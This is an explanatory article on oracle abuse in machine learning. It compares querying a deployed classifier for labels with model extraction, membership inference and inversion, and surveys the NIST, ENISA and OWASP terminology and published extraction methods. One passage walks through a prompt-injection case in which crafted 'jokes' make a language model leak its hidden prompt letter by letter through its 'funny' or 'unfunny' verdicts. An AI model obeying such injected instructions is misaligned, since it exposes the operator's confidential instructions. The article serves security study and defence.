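# Oracle abuse in machine learning: using a deployed model as a labelling service, and how this differs from model inversion and membership inference

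## What does it mean to use a model as an oracle?

Oracle abuse exploits a machine-learning model through its ordinary, correct answers, without breaking into the system. The attacker sends chosen inputs to someone else's deployed model and keeps the answers as labels. With enough labels, the attacker can copy the model, evade it or train a different one, for a purpose that the owner forbids or that harms the owner. Membership inference and model inversion need the same access, but they are used to reveal facts about the model's training data.

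### What a classifier returns

A hypothetical dermatology clinic has 10,000 photographs of its patients' skin lesions, each with a doctor's finding such as "melanoma" or "benign mole". The clinic wants software that assigns one of these findings to a photograph no doctor has seen. This software is a classifier, which *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) defines as a model that learns a mapping between inputs and a set of classes. The paper's example is a malware detector, which sorts programs into benign and malicious. The clinic's photographs and findings make up the training set. Each finding is a label, and so is the classifier's answer for a new photograph.

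The classifier is a large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means repeatedly running the photographs through the formula, measuring how far the results are from the doctors' findings, and adjusting the parameters to reduce the difference. The clinic then freezes the parameters and deploys the model on new photographs. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) separates the two phases because an attacker can corrupt the data used in training or probe the model once it is deployed. Oracle abuse happens after deployment. Training a large network can take months and cost millions of dollars (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, 2024), so an owner has good reason to keep the parameters private.

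For each photograph the classifier computes one number per class, a confidence score, which is the probability it assigns to that class. A photograph might come out at 0.72 for melanoma, 0.25 for benign mole and 0.03 for everything else. The label is simply the class with the largest score. Papernot and colleagues write O_j(x) for the score that the model O assigns to class j on input x, and define the label as

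Õ(x) = arg max_j O_j(x),

that is, the j for which the score is highest. This step discards a good deal. A lesion at 0.72 and a lesion at 0.99 both come back as "melanoma", and the user cannot tell the doubtful case from the clear one.

How much of this an outsider sees is up to the owner. Carlini and colleagues use a scale of five levels from earlier work:

1. the most likely label and nothing else;
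2. that label with its probability;
3. the few most likely labels with their probabilities;
4. every label with its probability;
5. the raw numbers (logits) from which the network calculates the probabilities.

The least informative oracle, a classifier that returns only one of two labels, reveals one bit per query. Commercial services have often returned more. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) compared the offerings of Google, Amazon and Microsoft and found that all three returned confidence scores for ordinary classification. For decision trees, which work through a branching series of questions, Google and Microsoft also returned the exact leaf, or branch end, where the computation stopped.

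### Queries without the parameters

The clinic can share its classifier by handing over the file, including the parameters, or by keeping the file on its own server and selling predictions. Model owners usually sell predictions through a prediction API, an interface that lets a customer's program submit a photograph and get a result back. They commonly charge by the query. In 2019, according to Chandrasekaran and colleagues, Amazon charged a hundredth of a cent per online prediction.

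A customer of such an API has query access. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists this in a taxonomy of attacks as one of six capabilities an attacker may have, along with others such as control of the training data or the model itself. NIST's glossary applies the term to anyone who can send queries to a trained model and "obtain predictions or generations", where "generations" refers to the output of models that produce text or images. An attack that uses little or nothing beyond query access is black-box. An attack made with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and design, is white-box, and NIST calls anything in between gray-box.

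The MIT course notes *Data Privacy and Security* give an example of each kind. In the first, a cloud company runs an image classifier behind an API. The company assumes that an attacker can submit any image and see the resulting probabilities, up to 1,000 times an hour, but cannot see the network's intermediate results or compute gradients, which show how the output would change if the input changed slightly. In the second, a hospital trains a model to predict which patients will need intensive care and publishes the full model for other hospitals to download and use. An attacker then has the weights and can study them for as long as they like.

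An attacker with only API access may still know the model's architecture, because the company may have described it in a published paper and kept only the weights secret. The attacker can also submit any grid of coloured pixels as an image. A skin-lesion classifier with no class for "not skin" will assign a skin finding even to a photograph of a cat. The attacker can therefore query the model with images that no patient would produce, if those are the informative ones.

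### Where the word comes from

The technical use of "oracle" goes back to Alan Turing's *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939). Turing supposed that there was some unspecified means of solving a certain class of mathematical problems, "a kind of oracle as it were", and said nothing more about it except that it could not be a machine. He then imagined machines that follow a fixed table of rules until they reach a special state, where they query the oracle and take one path if the answer is yes and another if it is no. Turing could prove things about these machines without knowing how the oracle worked. For instance, he showed that even they cannot answer every question about machines of their own kind.

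Turing insisted on only one property of an oracle, that it not be a machine. Modern usage has dropped that requirement, since a deployed classifier is a machine, but an oracle is still something a user can query for answers without seeing how it works.

Cryptographers adopted the word for a more practical concern. Suppose an attacker has intercepted an encrypted message and can get some device to decrypt other messages. The device is then a decryption oracle, and it can help the attacker read the intercepted message even if it never decrypts that message directly. The standard illustration uses RSA, a cipher in which anybody can encrypt with a public key but only the holder of a private key can decrypt. In a version with toy numbers, the public rule for encrypting is to raise the message to the third power and keep the remainder after division by 33.

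1. The secret message is 4. Its third power is 64, which leaves a remainder of 31, so 31 is what the attacker intercepts.
2. The attacker picks a number, say 2, and encrypts it with the same public rule, which gives 8.
3. The attacker multiplies the two encrypted numbers, 31 × 8 = 248, and keeps the remainder, 17.
4. The device would refuse to decrypt 31, but 17 looks like any other message. It decrypts 17 and returns 8.
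5. Multiplying encrypted numbers multiplies the messages inside them, so 8 is twice the secret. Half of 8 is 4.

The device answered one permitted question, and answered it correctly. The secret leaked because the attacker had chosen the question.

This trick was already well known when Daniel Bleichenbacher showed, in *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* (1998), that it can work even if the oracle reveals only one bit per query. Some web servers of the time revealed that bit by returning an error whenever a decrypted message lacked the standard format, in which the first two bytes have fixed values. The attacker disguises the intercepted message with one multiplier after another, as in the toy example, and watches for the error. Only about one random number in 65,000 begins with the right two bytes, so nearly all attempts fail, but each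 success narrows the range that contains the secret until one candidate remains. Bleichenbacher estimated that about a million queries would be enough for a 1,024-bit key. According to iTnews Asia's *"Marvin" breathes new life into Bleichenbacher's timing oracle attack*, researchers revived the attack in 2018 under the name ROBOT, and a Red Hat researcher has since found the weakness exploitable again.

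*Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* describes the oracle as a threat model "borrowed from the cryptography community", in which the adversary may send the model any input and observe the output. It proposes comparing attacks by how many queries they need and how much each answer reveals. Papernot and colleagues call the model under attack "the oracle"; a plainer name is the target model. The analogy with cryptography is a little loose, because the number 8 was useful to the codebreaker only as a clue to something else, whereas the label "melanoma" on a previously unlabelled photograph is useful as it stands.

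(The "oracle AI" of the literature on superintelligence is something else: a hypothetical, very capable system that its builders would confine to answering questions in the hope of keeping it safe.)

### Membership queries and membership inference

Learning theory, the mathematical study of what can be learned from what evidence, also uses oracles, and its term "membership query" is easy to confuse with membership inference. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) studied a learner that tries to identify an unknown set by querying oracles. In a membership query, the learner submits one item and finds out whether it belongs to the set. In her poker example, the set contains every pair of hands in which the first hand beats the second. The learner, who does not know the rules, submits a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, and the oracle answers no because the jacks win.

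A membership query is a request for a label. For the clinic's classifier, the query would be "does this photograph belong among the melanomas?" *Computational Learning Theory*, a set of University of Oxford lecture notes, also calls it a "value query", which avoids confusion with membership inference.

Membership inference concerns a different set, the training set. Someone who attempts it wants to know whether the clinic used this very photograph to build the model. That is independent of whether the photograph shows a melanoma, since a photograph of a melanoma taken last week in another country was never in the clinic's training set. The API is built to answer the membership query, but an attacker has to work out from indirect signs whether a photograph was in the training set. Both terms can appear in the same paper, as they do in Chandrasekaran and colleagues, who use "membership query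 learning" for a way of choosing which points to have labelled and "membership inference" for the attack on training data.

Angluin's framework also makes it possible to count the questions a learner needs, and the number varies widely. If 1,024 positions in a row are labelled "benign" up to some unknown point and "malignant" after it, a learner who always asks about the middle of the remaining stretch finds the point in 10 questions. Chandrasekaran and colleagues use this halving strategy to show why a learner who chooses the questions can need far fewer labels than one who takes examples as they come. But if the unknown set is a single item out of 1,024, with no pattern to go by, each "no" rules out only one candidate, and Angluin proved that the learner may need 1,023 questions. How much an attacker can learn from queries therefore depends on how regular the function behind the interface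 is, and for a real classifier one has to find out by experiment.

In active learning, where a program selects the examples to be labelled, the "oracle" that labels them is often a human annotator. People are slow, and they balk at labelling the meaningless images that a program may generate. A deployed model queried through an API has neither drawback. Someone who sends it unlabelled photographs is using the owner's model as the oracle in place of a human annotator.

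### Three customers of the clinic

Suppose the clinic has trained its classifier on the 10,000 patient photographs and now sells access through an API that returns a finding and confidence scores for each picture a customer submits. Three outsiders open accounts.

A rival company has 50,000 lawfully gathered photographs of skin lesions but no findings to go with them. It sends all 50,000 to the API, stores the answers and uses them to train its own classifier. It has no interest in who the clinic's patients are.

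An insurer with a photograph of one person's skin wants to know whether it was among the 10,000 training photographs, because a yes would mean that the person had been a patient at the clinic. The insurer may not care about the skin finding itself. In MIT's starker example, a model's training set contains only people with HIV, so establishing that someone is in the set discloses their diagnosis.

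The last customer has no photograph of the patient and wants to use the classifier's answers to reconstruct what the patient's picture looked like, or to deduce a personal detail about the patient that the clinic knows.

All three send images through the same interface that paying dermatologists use, and the classifier processes each image the same way and returns an ordinary answer.

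## What has been called an oracle attack, and what does "oracle abuse" cover?

Security researchers have used "oracle attack" for at least four things: copying a model, any attack that works by querying one, the trial and error that precedes other attacks, and a way of reading a chatbot's hidden instructions. "Oracle abuse" is not an established label for any of them. It is not a category in the classifications of machine learning attacks published by NIST, ENISA (the EU's cybersecurity agency) or OWASP (a nonprofit that publishes free security guidance). Of the clinic's three difficult customers, only the rival, all three, or none would count as oracle attackers, depending on the definition used.

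### From copying a model to any attack by query

The narrowest use of the term is also one of the earliest. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues write that adversaries use "oracle attacks to extract the model itself". *SoK* is the 2018 conference version of *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, the survey that traced the oracle threat model to cryptography. In this sense, the rival is an oracle attacker but the insurer is not.

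A few pages later, however, Papernot and colleagues define the attack by its method. The adversary sends the model specially designed inputs and studies the outputs, and the definition doesn't specify what the adversary wants to learn. Their discussion of what oracle access allows covers membership tests and the reconstruction of training data as well as model extraction. The survey therefore contained both a name for a goal and a description of a kind of access, and later writers could build on either.

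NIST defined oracle attacks by the attacker's access to the model. In the draft *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019) tried to give the field a common vocabulary. They took the most widespread terms from more than a dozen surveys and, where definitions differed, preferred those that were recent, general and common. They divide attacks on a deployed model into two groups. In an evasion attack, the adversary alters an input so that the model misclassifies it. In an oracle attack, the adversary queries the model to gather information about it or its training data. The draft lists extraction, inversion and membership inference as varieties of oracle attack, so all three of the clinic's customers count as oracle attackers.

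The draft does not keep to this. In a passage on consequences, Tabassi and colleagues write that a model can be exposed by an extraction attack, which reveals its architecture or parameters, or by an oracle attack, which lets the adversary build a substitute. They class inversion and membership inference separately, as ways of exposing data. An oracle attack in that passage therefore covers only the rival's project. In their glossary, they define its purpose as learning about the model to "craft better attacks", which does not fit the insurer, who wants to know about one patient and plans no further attack. They also use "oracle" for a type of attacker knowledge, where it means having input-output pairs from the target.

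Their entry on membership attacks is loose in a way that matters more, because it covers finding out whether a data point was in the training set "or part of the same distribution as the training dataset". Learning that a photo was in the clinic's training set reveals that somebody was a patient, but learning that it comes from the same distribution discloses nothing about anyone, since a photo of a stranger's lesion taken last week with the same kind of camera could well come from that distribution too.

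NIST withdrew the draft in March 2023, when it published a replacement. By then ENISA had adopted the broad sense too. ENISA's *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021), which draws on a review of more than 200 documents, lists "Oracle" as one of six main threats. Its definition repeats, almost word for word, the one *SoK* gave three years earlier. ENISA adds that it is as if the attacker "made the model talk", and that the attacker may learn about the model, through extraction, or about its training data, through membership inference and inversion. ENISA's example is an attacker who studies input-output pairs to retrieve training data, whereas the standard example had previously been model theft.

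ENISA treats "model or data disclosure", another of its six threats, separately from oracle attacks. It explains in a footnote that it did so to deal with the specifics of each and give both "a fair representation", but concedes that oracle attacks could also be seen as a kind of disclosure peculiar to machine learning. The separation makes sense because disclosure can happen at more stages of a model's life. A careless employee or a contractor with poor security can leak data or parameters at any time, and ENISA marks disclosure as a risk at all ten stages. It marks oracle attacks at only one, the monitoring of a model in use, because the attacker needs a running model to query.

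Even so, ENISA seems to have had leaks in mind. The weaknesses it associates with oracle attacks include outputs that reveal too much about the model and models that let an outsider retrieve private information. A classifier that returns only a label for each photograph may have neither weakness, but the rival can still train on its answers.

### Experiments, replicas and hidden instructions

An older chapter of OWASP's AI security guide, *2. Threats through use*, explains that many attacks require experimenting with the model, and that this experimentation is known as an oracle attack. A spammer who keeps rewording a message to see which version passes the filter is carrying out an oracle attack. The rival with 50,000 photographs is a doubtful case, since a bulk upload involves no trial and error.

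The oracle can also be the attacker's own model. According to OWASP's *5. AI security testing*, someone who has stolen a model's functionality can build a replica and use it "as an oracle" to prepare further attacks. The owner of the original model cannot see or limit queries to the replica.

*Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), written for the security consultancy NCC Group, provides a fourth sense. Its example is a service that passes users' jokes to a language model and reports whether the model labels them "funny" or "unfunny". Users never see the model's own text, and any other reply from the model produces an error message. The attacker wants to read the initialization prompt, which is the set of written instructions the operator gave the model in advance.

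The attacker therefore submits an instruction instead of a joke, telling the model to answer "funny" if the first word of its first prompt begins with a letter from A to M, and "unfunny" otherwise. If the model complies, each answer halves the number of possible letters, so at most five answers will identify one letter out of 26. A program can work through the rest of the prompt in the same way. Language models sometimes invent things, so any single answer is unreliable, and nccdavid recommends repeating and rewording the questions.

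This is much closer to Bleichenbacher's attack on encrypted messages than to anything the rival does, because the attacker uses the word "funny" as a clue to a secret rather than as a judgment of a joke.

The same analysis by nccdavid puts model copying under "Extraction Attacks", together with inversion and membership inference, and treats the oracle attack as one of several tools for extracting a prompt. This nearly reverses the 2019 NIST arrangement, in which Tabassi and colleagues made extraction a type of oracle attack.

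### What replaced the term

OWASP has since rewritten its chapter and renamed it *2. Input threats*. The later version omits the sentence about oracle attacks from its opening. It has one entry for "model exfiltration", in which an attacker collects a model's inputs and outputs and trains a new model on them, and another that covers both inversion and membership inference. The word "oracle" still appears in a cross-reference from the second entry to ENISA's table of threats. A reader who saw the word only there would think it meant attacks on training data, which is almost the opposite of its meaning in *SoK*.

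The same cross-references point to entries in ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American research organization MITRE. ATLAS lists both membership inference and inversion under "Exfiltration via AI Inference API". MITRE in effect groups these attacks by the channel they use, as ENISA does, but includes the channel in the category's name.

NIST's 2019 draft taxonomy listed "oracle" among its keywords. The current version, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), does not, and its index of attacks has no such category. It treats query access as a capability and classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, so attacks that need the same access can fall into different categories. Black-box evasion is an integrity violation, while model extraction, reconstruction, membership inference and property inference (learning some general fact about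 the training set) are privacy compromises.

This is a clear improvement for most purposes, but model extraction doesn't fit well under privacy, because someone who copies a malware detector learns nothing about anyone's private life. The 2019 draft classed extraction as a breach of confidentiality and treated privacy as a narrower category within confidentiality, reserved for personal information. The 2025 index has no heading for the confidentiality of the model itself.

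One argument for the new placement is that models memorize at least part of their training data, as Papernot and colleagues point out, so a person who extracts a model may also get some of that data. It is less clear how far this applies to a substitute that the attacker has trained on answers collected from the original model. OWASP considers such copies useful mainly for planning evasion, and says that other attacks need a much more detailed copy than this method can usually produce.

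The index also has no obvious place for collecting a chatbot's answers to train a competing chatbot. Vassilev and colleagues list attacks on predictive AI, such as classifiers, separately from attacks on generative AI, which produces text or images, and model extraction appears only in the predictive list. The generative list includes prompt extraction, which covers the trick with the jokes. Its misuse heading contains only prompt injection, the use of crafted instructions to make a model misbehave.

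### A working definition

"Model extraction" comes close to describing what the rival does, but it refers to a result, a copy of the model. Someone who has a model label 50,000 photographs may instead want the labels to train a larger system with a different job. "Oracle abuse" can serve as a name for the method, which is to use a deployed model's valid outputs to label inputs of one's own choosing, for a purpose that the owner forbids or that harms the owner.

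The outputs have to be valid, meaning that the model is doing the job its owner deployed it to do. A valid output can still be wrong. If the clinic's classifier labels a mole as a melanoma, any paying dermatologist would get the same wrong label, and the rival's new training set will contain it. The trick with the jokes doesn't meet this requirement, because the attacker has diverted the model from judging jokes to answering questions about its instructions. A successful evasion doesn't meet it either, because the spammer has caused the filter to misclassify a message. But the spammer may well have committed oracle abuse beforehand, by collecting the filter's ordinary verdicts and training a substitute model to practise on.

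The attacker must choose the inputs, but anyone may have taken the photographs. This excludes two methods that OWASP lists under model exfiltration: harvesting a model's logs and intercepting its traffic. A thief who steals the clinic's logs gets thousands of photographs with findings attached and may train an excellent copy on them, but is limited to the photographs other customers submitted. That theft is an ordinary data breach, which no limit on queries would have prevented.

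In oracle abuse, the attacker's gain has to be the model's judgement on the submitted inputs, so the rival would be content with the labels alone. This separates oracle abuse from the two attacks on training data, membership inference and model inversion. The insurer also submits a photograph of its own choosing and receives a valid answer, but it studies the answer only for signs that the classifier met this photograph in training. If it could learn that some other way, it would not need the finding at all. The customer who tries to reconstruct a patient's picture may submit thousands of intermediate images, and the label of each one matters only as a hint about what to change next.

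These three conditions still describe the dermatologist who pays for a second opinion on a difficult mole. The rival's use is abuse only because the clinic forbids it or is harmed by it. If the clinic sold a licence to train on its classifier's answers, the rival could send the same 50,000 photographs and get the same labels without committing abuse. The same difficulty arises in practice, and OWASP warns that heavy use across a wide range of inputs always needs further analysis because it may be benign.

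### The case for each definition

The broad sense of "oracle attack" suits people who have to defend a model. The clinic receives three streams of photographs on its server and cannot see the senders' motives. Many of its possible defences are also the same in each case. OWASP recommends monitoring use, limiting the rate of queries and restricting who may have an account as defences against model exfiltration, inversion and membership inference. A single heading is convenient for an engineer deciding whether to open an API, who wants to know everything a stranger with an account could do.

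One attack can also prepare for another. ENISA describes oracle attacks as possible preparation for evasion or for poisoning, which means corrupting a model or its training data. The same set of answers may also serve two purposes. Suppose the rival later discovers that a few of its photographs show the clinic's patients. The confidence scores it saved to train its own model could then help it work out whose pictures the clinic had used for training.

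The broad term "oracle attack" groups together risks that vary independently. If the clinic had trained its classifier entirely on public photographs with published findings, membership inference would reveal nothing secret, but the labels could still be valuable to a rival that would otherwise have to pay dermatologists. A classifier that performed worse than a free alternative would not be worth copying, but it might still reveal that a particular person was a patient. The owner of either model would therefore learn very little from an auditor's report that it "resists oracle attacks".

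The rival and the insurer also harm different people. The rival costs the clinic money, but the clinic can at least set terms of service and monitor its own logs. The insurer harms a patient who has no contract with the API's customers and may never learn of the query. Papernot and colleagues similarly distinguish the model's value as intellectual property from the privacy of the people whose data went into it.

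Some precautions apply to all of these attacks, but other defences differ. Against inversion and membership inference, OWASP advises keeping the model small so that it cannot store details of individual records. Against exfiltration, it suggests a watermark, a hidden marker that might help the owner recognize a copy, although it doubts that watermarks work well when the copy was trained on collected answers. Neither measure can replace the other, and differential privacy is similarly limited because it protects training records but not labels.

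The narrow definition also has drawbacks. It depends on the attacker's goal, which outsiders can rarely observe. It excludes some conduct that most people would call abusive, such as extracting hidden prompts. It also does not match the existing literature, where a search for "oracle attack" will turn up inversion and membership inference as well as copying. Using "oracle abuse" for the narrow sense and "oracle attack" for the broad one reduces that confusion but does not remove it. "Query access" is clearer than either term where only the attacker's access is at issue.

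## What can an attacker build from a classifier's labels?

An attacker who collects enough of a classifier's labels can build a copy of it. The copy can be exact, down to the parameters, if the classifier is small. For a large classifier, the attacker usually trains a second model on the labels, and this model agrees with the target most of the time. A rough copy is often good enough for finding inputs that the target misclassifies. Some attackers don't need a copy because they only want the target's label for a file of their own.

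### Solving for the parameters

Some models give way to school algebra. Suppose the clinic also sells a small classifier that takes two numbers describing a lesion, its asymmetry x₁ and the evenness of its colour x₂, both between 0 and 1, and returns the probability of melanoma. The classifier is a logistic regression. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds a constant b (the intercept), and converts the total z into a probability p:

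z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The clinic keeps the weights (2 and −1) and the intercept (0.5) secret. An attacker who knows the form of the model, but none of these three numbers, sends three inputs:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | Log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 |

Taking the log-odds reverses the conversion and recovers z. At (0, 0) both weights are multiplied by zero, so z is the intercept, 0.5. At (1, 0), z is the intercept plus the first weight, so the first weight is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. At (0, 1), the same subtraction gives −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 for the second weight. The attacker now has the whole model and can run it locally without paying for another query.

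In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues used this algebra against the commercial services of the time. A model with d input numbers has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 answers are enough, provided that no query is a combination of the others. For the logistic regressions they trained on public data sets, this took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies chose the same class as the originals on every input tested. The number of queries does not depend on the size of the training set, so a model that the clinic fitted to a million patients takes no more queries to copy than one it fitted to a hundred. No query depends on an earlier answer, so the attacker can send them all in one batch.

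Models with more than two classes take more work to copy. Each answer contains several probabilities, but the equations have no direct solution, so the attacker has a program adjust guessed parameters until they reproduce the answers. Tramèr and colleagues copied a five-class model with 530 parameters in 530 queries, and the copy agreed with the original on every tested input. Copying a small neural network with 2,225 parameters took 11,125 queries to reach 99.96% agreement. With networks, the program may also settle on parameters that fit the collected answers fairly well but give different answers from the target on other inputs.

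An attacker can use confidence scores to reconstruct a decision tree, even though it has no smooth formula to solve. Each leaf tends to have its own score, so if the attacker changes one feature at a time, a change in the score shows that the input has moved to another branch. Tramèr and colleagues reconstructed a 26-leaf tree, trained on German credit records, with 1,150 queries to the BigML service.

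The researchers attacked online models that they had trained in their own accounts, and these models were small even for 2016. The experiments are good evidence that the services' answers contained enough information to copy such models. They are much weaker evidence that an attacker could copy a photograph classifier with millions of parameters, because even one query per parameter would mean millions of queries.

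### When only the class comes back

The clinic could return only "melanoma" or "benign", without probabilities. The attacker could then no longer do the log-odds calculation, but could still find the boundary between the classes by repeated halving.

In the small example, the model labels (0, 1) benign and (1, 0) melanoma, so the label must change somewhere on the line between them. The attacker queries the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), and gets "melanoma", so the change is in the half nearer to (0, 1). The next midpoint, (0.25, 0.75), is also "melanoma", and the one after that, (0.125, 0.875), is "benign". These three queries narrow the search to an eighth of the line. The true crossing is at (1/6, 5/6), and 20 queries would locate it to within a millionth of the line's length.

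The attacker finds a second boundary point the same way, and the two points determine the whole boundary, here the line x₂ = 2x₁ + 0.5, but not the model's parameters. A model with weights 4 and −2 and intercept 1 would give every input the same label as the clinic's model, but it would return 0.731 for (0, 0) instead of 0.622. Labels alone therefore let the attacker copy the model's classifications but not its confidence scores, which may be enough for a rival that wants to sell diagnoses.

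Lowd and Meek described line searches of this kind in 2005, with spam filters in mind. When Tramèr and colleagues ran the attack on their two-class models, it needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving equations. They did better by training a copy and repeatedly querying the points where it was least certain, which reached over 99% agreement with 827 queries. For models with more classes, copying from labels alone took about 100 times as many queries as copying from probabilities, or about 26,000 on average. In these tests, withholding the scores increased the number of queries needed but did not prevent copying.

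### Training on the answers

Nobody copies a large photograph classifier by solving for a handful of unknowns. The attacker trains a substitute model instead, usually in a loop:

1. Gather some inputs.
2. Send them to the target and store the labels.
3. Train the substitute on the pairs, as if the labels had come from a human expert.
4. Use the substitute to pick or generate new inputs that look informative, and return to step 2.

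The rival company with 50,000 photographs can stop after step 3. An attacker with fewer photographs or a limit on queries has to choose its inputs more carefully.

An attacker can use a program to choose which inputs to have labelled, as in active learning. Chandrasekaran and colleagues argue that model extraction is essentially active learning, except that the attacker may also invent inputs that would never occur naturally. In theory, learning a linear classifier with d inputs to within an error of ε takes a number of random examples roughly proportional to d/ε. Under suitable assumptions about the data, the number of well-chosen examples needed is proportional only to d·log(1/ε). Reducing the error from 1% to 0.1% then takes ten times as many random examples, but only one and a half times as many well-chosen ones.

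In their experiments, they extracted most linear classifiers from labels alone with about 900 queries, which cost nine cents at Amazon's online price. They also modified the uncertainty-based method of Tramèr and colleagues, making it 5 to 224 times more efficient against kernel support vector machines, classifiers that can draw curved boundaries.

Neural networks have been harder to copy from labels. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked small ones using only labels, choosing queries cleverly gave little benefit over choosing them at random. They needed 108,200 queries per model to reach 99.16% agreement on test data.

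The other approach is to send whatever images are easy to get. In *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy and colleagues, 2019), the attacker queries an image classifier with pictures that may have nothing to do with its task and trains a "knockoff" on the results. According to *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), this attacker knows nothing about the target's architecture, training data or purpose, or even what its classes mean. The inputs come from ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs of everyday objects. Orekondy and colleagues' knockoffs still performed well, even when their architecture differed from the target's, and the team made what they call a "reasonable" copy of a commercial image-analysis service for $30.

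If the clinic's classifier scores a picture of a cat as 0.6 melanoma and 0.4 benign mole, the scores are worthless as a diagnosis but still carry some information about which colours and textures raise the melanoma score. This is probably part of the reason pictures of cats can teach a model about moles.

The attacker in *Knockoff Nets* also had two advantages that a stranger with an account might lack or have to find elsewhere. The target returned a full set of probabilities for every image, and the attacker started from a public network that had already learned a great deal about images in general, which left it less to learn from the target's labels.

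*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) reran the attack and confirmed that it works, but found that additional ImageNet queries helped less when the attacker started with more relevant knowledge. The rival with 50,000 real photographs of lesions would therefore probably gain little from querying another 50,000 unrelated ImageNet images. The method remains a standard benchmark, and *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses it as one of its two test attacks.

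An attacker with no suitable images can synthesize them. Papernot and colleagues' substitute models failed to learn from random noise, probably because noise looks nothing like the inputs the target was trained to classify. Later attacks train a second network to generate useful queries, but *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports that these attacks need millions of queries, while *Knockoff Nets* needs thousands.

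### What counts as a copy

These experiments measure success in different ways, so their percentages are not directly comparable. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three goals.

- **Task accuracy** is how often the copy gives the correct answer.
- **Fidelity** is how often the copy gives the same answer as the target, right or wrong, on some chosen range of inputs.
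- **Functional equivalence** means that the copy gives the same output as the target on every possible input.

Suppose the clinic's classifier is right about 900 photographs out of 1,000. A substitute that is also right about 900 has the same task accuracy. But if its 100 mistakes fall on different photographs, the two models disagree about 200 of them, and the fidelity is only 80%. Another substitute might match all 1,000 of the classifier's labels, including the 100 mistakes. It would have perfect fidelity on these photographs but might still not be functionally equivalent, because it could behave differently on other inputs, such as a photograph of a cat.

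The rival wants task accuracy, because its product should be right where the clinic's is wrong, and fidelity beyond a certain point would make the product worse. An attacker who wants to fool the clinic's classifier needs fidelity, because the copy must share the classifier's mistakes. Jagielski and colleagues accordingly list *Knockoff Nets* as an attack aimed at task accuracy and the work of Papernot and colleagues as one aimed at fidelity.

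Fidelity also depends on which inputs are used to measure it. The copies of small neural networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained on labels agreed with the originals on 99.16% of realistic test data and on 98.24% of inputs drawn uniformly from everything the model would accept. That gap is small, but for a model that classifies photographs, realistic inputs are a tiny fraction of all possible images, and a copy that agrees with the original on them may not agree on the rest.

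There are limits to what an attacker can achieve with queries alone. Jagielski and colleagues show that a network can be built to give a response on only a minute fraction of its inputs, so an attacker learns about that response only if they happen to query one of them. With 8-bit pixels, a hidden layer of just 12 neurons can confine the response to one in 256⁴ inputs, or about one in 4.3 billion. Checking that a copy is equivalent to the original is NP-hard even with the parameters of both models. No generally fast method is known, so experiments report how often the two models agree on a sample of inputs.

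Copies made by training face a further obstacle. A broad family of learning methods, including the usual ones, provably needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with depth to learn deep networks with random parameters. Real networks don't have random parameters, so the theorem doesn't rule out a good copy of any particular product, but it does make perfect fidelity an unlikely outcome of training. An attacker who wants functional equivalence has to recover the parameters instead.

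### Recovering the parameters of a deep network

Most work on this problem concerns ReLU networks, in which each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Each neuron is therefore either on or off, and the network's output has a kink at the inputs where a neuron switches.

Suppose a network has one input x, one hidden neuron and the output 3 × max(0, 2x − 1). The output stays at zero until x reaches 0.5 and then climbs with a slope of 6. An attacker who can see the output finds the kink by halving, as before, and measures the slope on the far side. The attacker can then reproduce the function exactly as 6 × max(0, x − 0.5), without learning that the inner weight is 2 and the outer weight 3. Jagielski and colleagues point out that this ambiguity is unavoidable, because multiplying what goes into a ReLU neuron by a positive number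 and dividing what comes out by the same number leaves the function unchanged. Recovering the parameters therefore means recovering them up to this kind of rescaling.

A real network has many neurons in several layers, so the attacker collects many kinks, works out which neuron each belongs to, and recovers the network one layer at a time. A kink shows where a neuron switches on or off, but not which side of the kink it is active on. Researchers call this missing information the neuron's sign.

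Jagielski and colleagues carried out the first practical attack of this kind on two-layer networks, using very precise outputs. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, extended it to deeper networks and produced copies orders of magnitude more precise than earlier ones. They borrowed the differential attack from the study of ciphers, which, like neural networks, alternate linear and non-linear steps and involve a secret. They also relaxed functional equivalence to a measurable standard, which requires two models' outputs to differ by at most ε on all but a fraction δ of the inputs.

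All of this assumed that the attacker could see the network's raw numerical outputs. In 2024, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, whose five-level scale of outputs appeared earlier, proposed a method that uses only the label and whose running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows as a power of the network's size and not exponentially. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Take two inputs with different labels and find a point on the boundary between them by halving.
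2. Move along the boundary, which is flat for as long as no hidden neuron switches.
3. Where the boundary bends, a neuron has switched. Record the point and the boundary's direction on either side of it.
4. Group the bends that belong to the same neuron. Together they determine its weights, except for the sign.
5. Work out the sign and go on to the next layer.

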